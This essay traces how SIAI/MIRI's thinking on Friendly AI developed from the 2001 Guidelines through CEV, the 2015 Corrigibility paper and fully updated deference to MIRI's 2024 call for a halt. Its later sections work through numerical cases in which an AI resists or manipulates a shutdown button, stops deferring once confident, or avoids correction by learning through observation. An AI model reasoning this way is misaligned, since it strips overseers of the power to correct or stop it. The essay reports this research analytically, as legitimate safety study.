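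Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. Hibbard's answer shows that an AI could know the difference between a happy person and a doll, but not that it would care. If its reward comes from a program that recognises smiles, a better understanding of the world helps it find more ways to trigger that program. Because Hibbard values more than the sound of his wife's voice, he does not want the doll. Yudkowsky returned to the proposal in his later essay *Magical Categories* and noted that it was not a strawman, since Hibbard had published it in a peer-reviewed journal.

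Hibbard reasonably replied that the same objection would count against any definition of values tied to something observable. SIAI had avoided the problem by leaving its supergoal open, which let designers with bad motives interpret it as they liked. A regulator therefore has to choose between a goal exact enough to inspect, which may leave out something people care about, and a goal that an AI can revise, which gives the inspector little to check.

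In the passages Hibbard quotes from his reply, Yudkowsky said that democracy had "known bugs" and that he thought Congress could not understand how little it knew. These passages do not address the inspectors, licences or chip controls. Hibbard later added a note to his critique accusing SIAI of contempt for the democratic process, with links to this exchange and to a message from Samantha Atkins, a list member. Atkins argued that the public did not deserve such trust because most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map.

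### Later lists of recommendations

Goertzel, who had praised CFAI and then taken part in the 2003 discussion, later published a list of his own. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like those of humans. They doubted that anyone could guarantee Friendliness and aimed only to improve the odds. They recommended that developers:

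1. build an AI that can use every kind of ethical knowledge humans have, from empathy to explicit principles;
2. teach it ethics in stages suited to its development;
3. give it a stable hierarchy of goals;
4. keep its early self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved;
5. connect it to the "Global Brain" of people, computers and the internet;
6. help people with opposing views find common ground;
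7. create a community of AIs that can correct one another;
8. advance AI software and ethical theory together;
9. develop advanced AI soon, before better tools make progress too fast.

The third recommendation resembles SIAI's goal system, since in both the AI derives its subgoals from its top goals. But Goertzel and Pitt allowed several top goals and some activity that served none of them. They also suggested embedding the top goals in a network of related concepts to make them harder to remove. This may also make bad goals harder to remove, and SIAI had worried more about a wrong goal that the programmers could not correct.

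The two lists are closer on self-improvement. Like SIAI's controlled ascent, Goertzel and Pitt's fourth recommendation relies on the AI's own motive to consult others before it changes itself. The two sides differed more over who should work out what humanity values. CFAI and Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, left this to the AI. Goertzel and Pitt preferred people to do it themselves through long online discussions.

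"Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" (2012) agreed with CFAI that a ban on AGI would push development toward "rogue nations", and added that nobody could draw a clear line between AGI and ordinary software. A workshop of a dozen experts had recently failed to agree on a test for AGI. The lack of a clear line is also a problem for Hibbard's exemptions, though inspectors could at least measure computing power, which he proposed to limit. A LessWrong user who wrote about the paper found its case against regulation convincing but doubted that its nine methods would work in a hard takeoff.

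The idea that SIAI should issue guidelines came up again in mid-2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded. John Maxwell had started the thread *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas* after the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, finished a series on *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*. One entry, *Publish AI Research Guidelines*, was apparently Maxwell's own, since another participant credited him with "Safety Guideline ideas". It proposed that the institute recommend which lines of research to pursue, because persuading researchers to change direction seemed easier than persuading them to stop. The institute would first need people who understood all the major areas of AI research and knew what a Friendly design required. It would also have to decide whether to name the most dangerous research or leave it out.

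Someone replied that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was probably already working on such guidelines and might have them ready once its director, Nick Bostrom, finished his book. The same person thought Bostrom planned to involve SIAI in writing them. Neither the proposal nor the reply mentions that SIAI had published guidelines eleven years earlier.

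## How MIRI's thinking moved on, 2004 to 2026

By 2004 Yudkowsky regarded CFAI as out of date. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that his younger self had not got the theory of Friendly AI right on the first try, "not even close", although he could see the foundations of his new proposal in the old work. He later went further on his personal website, where he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name and adds, "I do not share his opinions." This includes the Guidelines, which date from 2001.

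Yudkowsky explained the change in a series of blog posts in September 2008. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalled treating Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan, in case his earlier views about morality were wrong. Because he gave up those views in small steps, he could keep his old strategy of starting to code as soon as SIAI had the money. This account makes him look worse than his messages from the time do. In November 2000, he had already said that he no longer assumed morality was objective. He admitted in the next post that he was unsure of the order of events.

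In that post, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes the idea that changed his mind. While thinking about human intelligence, natural selection and an imaginary device in a story he was writing, he realised that all three steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimization process. An AI's utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) determines where it steers. With a different function, the same machinery would steer somewhere else just as effectively.

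Some of his earlier claims about AI no longer made sense to him in these terms. One was that an AI might realise its goals were not what its programmers had meant. Recommendation 5 relies on the AI making that discovery.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dated his change of plan to late 2002, when he decided he had to say "I'm not ready to write code" and stop until he knew it was safe to continue. This attitude was very different from his confidence with McCullagh the year before, and it helps explain why he conceded so much to Hibbard in May 2003.

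A participant in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* called the old text obsolete but knew people at the institute who thought it made important points that appeared nowhere else. Another participant argued that nobody could understand the motives for the 2004 proposal without it.

### A new definition of Friendliness

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky first called Collective Volition, replaced only the part of the theory about what a Friendly AI should try to do. It starts from the difference between a decision and a volition. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Under the 2001 working standard, an AI was supposed to try to fulfil people's requests, and fulfilling Fred's request literally would get him an empty box.

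Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do this for all of humanity. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. It would then act where those wishes agreed. He named three things that could go wrong with a prediction:

- "Spread" means that the AI cannot predict what a person would want.
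- "Muddle" means that the person's wishes contradict one another.
- "Distance" means that the person today would find the predicted wish hard to understand.

CEV includes people's individual beliefs, moral arguments and influence on each other, whereas CFAI drew only on the mental machinery that people share. Yudkowsky kept CFAI's comparison with a laser, but he did not want a simple majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

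Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be more cautious about acting on a strange wish than about heeding a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That may justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with them. Two days after writing these rules, he decided that they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, but he left both the rules and his correction in the text.

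Central to the proposal was that CEV could be replaced. It was to be an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure good enough to ask people what they wanted instead. If they wanted a different procedure, or no such AI at all, it would rewrite itself or shut down. The Guidelines had treated the correction of mistaken goals as a set of features for developers to add, but Yudkowsky thought CEV's goal itself included the ability to change or stop the AI. This reduced the programmers' burden without removing it, because the first procedure still had to be right enough to recognise what people wanted.

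Yudkowsky kept several safeguards from 2001 in some form. If a young AI found humanity's wishes too chaotic to predict, it would leave the problem pending and either call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. The programmers could stop the AI before its final release but could not adjust the result to their liking: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. But Yudkowsky saw that a judge might mistake moral progress for disaster, just as an American from 1800 might have vetoed the America of 2000.

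The change removed some of the protection that volition-based Friendliness had offered individuals. By 2004, Yudkowsky was no longer sure that every nonconsensual effect was wrong, and he refused to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic because he expected to get some of the rights wrong. He accepted that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He chose to start with a collective decision because people could later move from it to individual control, whereas an AI that began by giving everyone separate control would have no way to change the rules between people.

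Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, judged the theory an improvement on the Guidelines because it dropped undefined terms such as "valid" and "good". This was generous, since Yudkowsky had replaced these terms with a procedure that he described in one place as "something complicated", and he warned readers that he was saying what he wanted, not how to do it.

Hibbard thought several of the old faults remained. SIAI still ignored politics, and he expected the American government to take over any small group that came close to building true AI. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor whose 1977 patent application for an encryption device had led the government to threaten him with prison if he publicised his work. Hibbard also asked what would happen if humanity's wishes failed to converge. SIAI's AI might shut down safely, but CEV is a design for one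 project's AI and would not stop someone else from building a different one.

His technical objections vary in strength. He argued that an AI needs some values to guide its learning long before it can predict humanity's wishes. This is a real gap in a document that leaves out how to build the AI. His charge that Yudkowsky was planning a "final" state for humanity was less fair, since CEV allows people to replace it. He also objected to SIAI's plan to prove that an AI's goal would stay the same, citing Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The theorem does not show that the statement SIAI wanted to prove is one of them.

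By 2008, stable goals had become central to SIAI's plans. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky hoped for a guarantee that an AI could change its own code a billion times and keep the same values. Such a guarantee would protect a mistaken goal as reliably as a correct one, so programmers would also need a way to change the goal.

### Correction as a separate problem

The institute, by then called MIRI, returned to this question in 2014. That October, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced work by its "Friendly AI research team" and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, called an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The paper required such an AI to tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably to help with them. It must not deceive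 or manipulate its programmers, it should repair broken safety measures or report them, and any new agents it builds must also be corrigible.

The paper retains the principle that safety should not mean restraining a hostile machine. Soares and colleagues compared penalties for deception to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. An AI with a reason to deceive would look for methods the penalties did not cover. They wanted an AI with no such reason, ideally because it understood that it might be flawed. This aim was much the same as that of Recommendation 7. Fourteen years after the Guidelines, the recommendation's author and his colleagues wrote that they were "not even close" to being able to formalise it.

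They studied the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. The agent acts once, sees whether the programmers press the button, and acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores normal work, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The difficulty is combining them. Suppose normal work scores 10. If shutting down scores 2, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down scores 20, the agent has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

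An obvious remedy, based on Armstrong's earlier work, is to make the agent indifferent. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus an adjustment:

adjustment = expected U_N if nobody presses − expected U_S if somebody presses

For any first action the agent takes, the expected value is now the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent won't give up any value to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when the button is pressed.

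Soares and colleagues found two faults in this solution. One is that the agent has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour in anything it builds. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery and could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. If this takes even slight effort, the agent will not do it, because the adjustment compensates it for any loss that the runaway machines cause under U_S.

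The second fault appears when the agent can link the button to other events. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of an unpressed button is 10. The adjustment raises the value of a pressed button to 10 as well. The agent then expects a score of 10 even though it has not influenced the coin. In a more realistic setting, it might arrange its own shutdown after every bad outcome.

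The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" left the shutdown problem open and treated failure to produce corrigible agents as sufficient reason to abandon a project. By that standard, the Guidelines could not have justified going ahead with one, since SIAI had described how a correctable AI should reason but had not shown that such an AI would remain correctable.

### When an uncertain AI stops deferring

The paper also argued that making an AI uncertain about its goal is not a complete solution, which put probabilistic supergoals in doubt. It describes an AI that tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. The AI would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Its programmers could correct its beliefs about satisfaction, but not the rule that made satisfaction its goal.

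Yudkowsky developed the objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from about 2017. An uncertain AI defers when asking has a higher expected value than acting. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2. If the AI asks first and the programmers reliably veto a bad plan, the result is worth +10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one. Asking then has an expected value of 6, so the AI should ask.

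After more observation, the AI becomes 99% confident that the plan is good. Acting is now worth 9.7 and asking 9.9. If the time or effort of asking lowers its value by 0.5, to 9.4, the AI should act without permission. With that reduction, it stops asking once its confidence passes 97.5%.

This is harmless if the AI has learned what people really want, but dangerous if it has learned everything its rule requires and still has the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to keep people around only until they tell it which colour that is.

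A capable AI might not wait that long. The programmers' veto is valuable to it only as information, and it may be able to get the same information by watching them. It could therefore avoid shutdown, keep learning and act later. In the first calculation, an AI that learned the truth by observation without losing anything would also expect 6, and it would not have to give anyone power over it.

Yudkowsky considered making the AI believe that it could never learn its true goal from people's behaviour. But the AI defers only because it thinks people's behaviour tends to serve that goal, and the same connection allows it to learn what the goal is. If it could learn nothing more, it would average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the result as a fixed goal. He thought a solution might need an AI that could believe its own reasoning about its goal would reach the wrong answer, even after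 taking that belief into account, but nobody knew how to build one.

The article was aimed at a research programme associated with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others had proposed that an AI should try to satisfy human preferences that it does not know and must infer from human behaviour. In 2022, Russell answered Yudkowsky in an exchange published on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that a method for learning preferences is real progress over writing them down, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the square root of an enormous number. He also argued that the AI would let people switch it off, because it would start with weak assumptions about their preferences and revise those assumptions gradually.

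Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule could be much simpler than a complete description of human values. But he wrote that an AI with the right rule would not need correction, and an AI with the wrong rule would not accept it. Russell's reply is strongest for an AI that starts with a wide enough range of possibilities and interprets human behaviour correctly. Gradual learning gives the AI's makers time to notice problems, which is valuable in practice, but it does not help if the AI's initial assumptions exclude what people want.

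CFAI proposed that the AI stop deferring to its programmers once it outgrew them, and relied on causal validity semantics to make this safe. The later objection applies here too, because an AI whose method of identifying errors is itself mistaken has no reason to let the programmers replace that method.

Researchers were still working from the 2015 requirements in 2026. The philosopher Elliott Thornley treats the shutdown problem as an engineering problem that decision theorists can help solve. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than the whole of human value. He separates an agent's objectives and ranks them, so that deference to people and access to the off switch always take priority over the assigned task. He proved that this approach gives corrigible behaviour in a formal model, whereas Soares and colleagues had only partial results. Developers would still have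 to get a real system to hold those objectives in that order.

### From written goals to trained networks

The Guidelines assume that an AI has a goal system its programmers can write and inspect. MIRI kept a version of this assumption for more than a decade. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm set aside the reinforcement learning agents of the day and considered a future AI with a utility function that assigns value to states of the world.

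MIRI did not expect anyone to write out all of human values. In an overview from about 2014, MIRI wrote that coding safe and useful decision criteria by hand "looks hopelessly difficult" and recommended methods that would let an AI learn them. Someone would still have to choose the learning rule and install it as the AI's goal.

Modern developers instead train neural networks. They start with a network that behaves more or less at random, score its behaviour, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve the score. They choose how to score the network but do not write the goals, if any, that it ends up pursuing, so a developer who wanted to follow recommendation 3 would have nowhere to enter a supergoal or its probability. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2022 with a deliberately trivial goal that nobody knew how to give a trained system, "maximize staples if snow is purple, else paperclips".

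Russell objected that this was true only of AI based purely on deep learning. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero combine a trained network with an old-fashioned search through possible moves, and future systems might also have parts that people can program. Yudkowsky conceded that developers can train a system to pursue a simple goal in an artificial world such as a game board. In the real world, he argued, they can score what a webcam shows, but they do not know how to direct the system toward the actual paperclips behind the image.

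Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same contrast central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the training process but not how the resulting numbers produce a system's behaviour. They also argue that rewarding a behaviour does not reliably produce a desire for what the trainers had in mind. Evolution, for example, favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Between 2001 and 2025, the main worry shifted from programmers writing the wrong goal to programmers being unable to choose the goal at all.

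### From opposing regulation to seeking a halt

MIRI's policy views changed more slowly than its technical views. In 2004 Yudkowsky still called politics a distraction from the technical problem. In 2008 he still thought his 2001 doubts about government control were mostly right, but he considered many of his hopes for science and private industry "equally wrongheaded".

The institute took a similar view around 2010. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI's benefits, and the advantage it would give whoever had it, would make a restrictive global treaty "very difficult to enforce". The institute therefore concentrated on promoting Friendly AI, though it also wanted research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race won by the least careful competitor.

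By 2024 MIRI had reversed its position. That January it announced that it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time and would prioritise policy and public communication. It wanted governments to agree to an international halt in progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same demand in their 2025 book, and that November MIRI's technical governance team published a draft agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and monitor the specialised chips it requires.

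A halt avoids one of CFAI's objections to regulation, that officials would write unworkable rules about how to make an AI Friendly, because inspectors can count chips without knowing which design is safe. Hibbard proposed similar chip controls and an international inspectorate in 2003, but he wanted governments to build a safe AI, whereas MIRI wants them to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. CFAI's other objection still applies. If better algorithms or cheaper hardware let small groups train dangerous systems, inspectors will have to find much smaller collections of chips, and a country outside the agreement will need fewer chips to train such a system.
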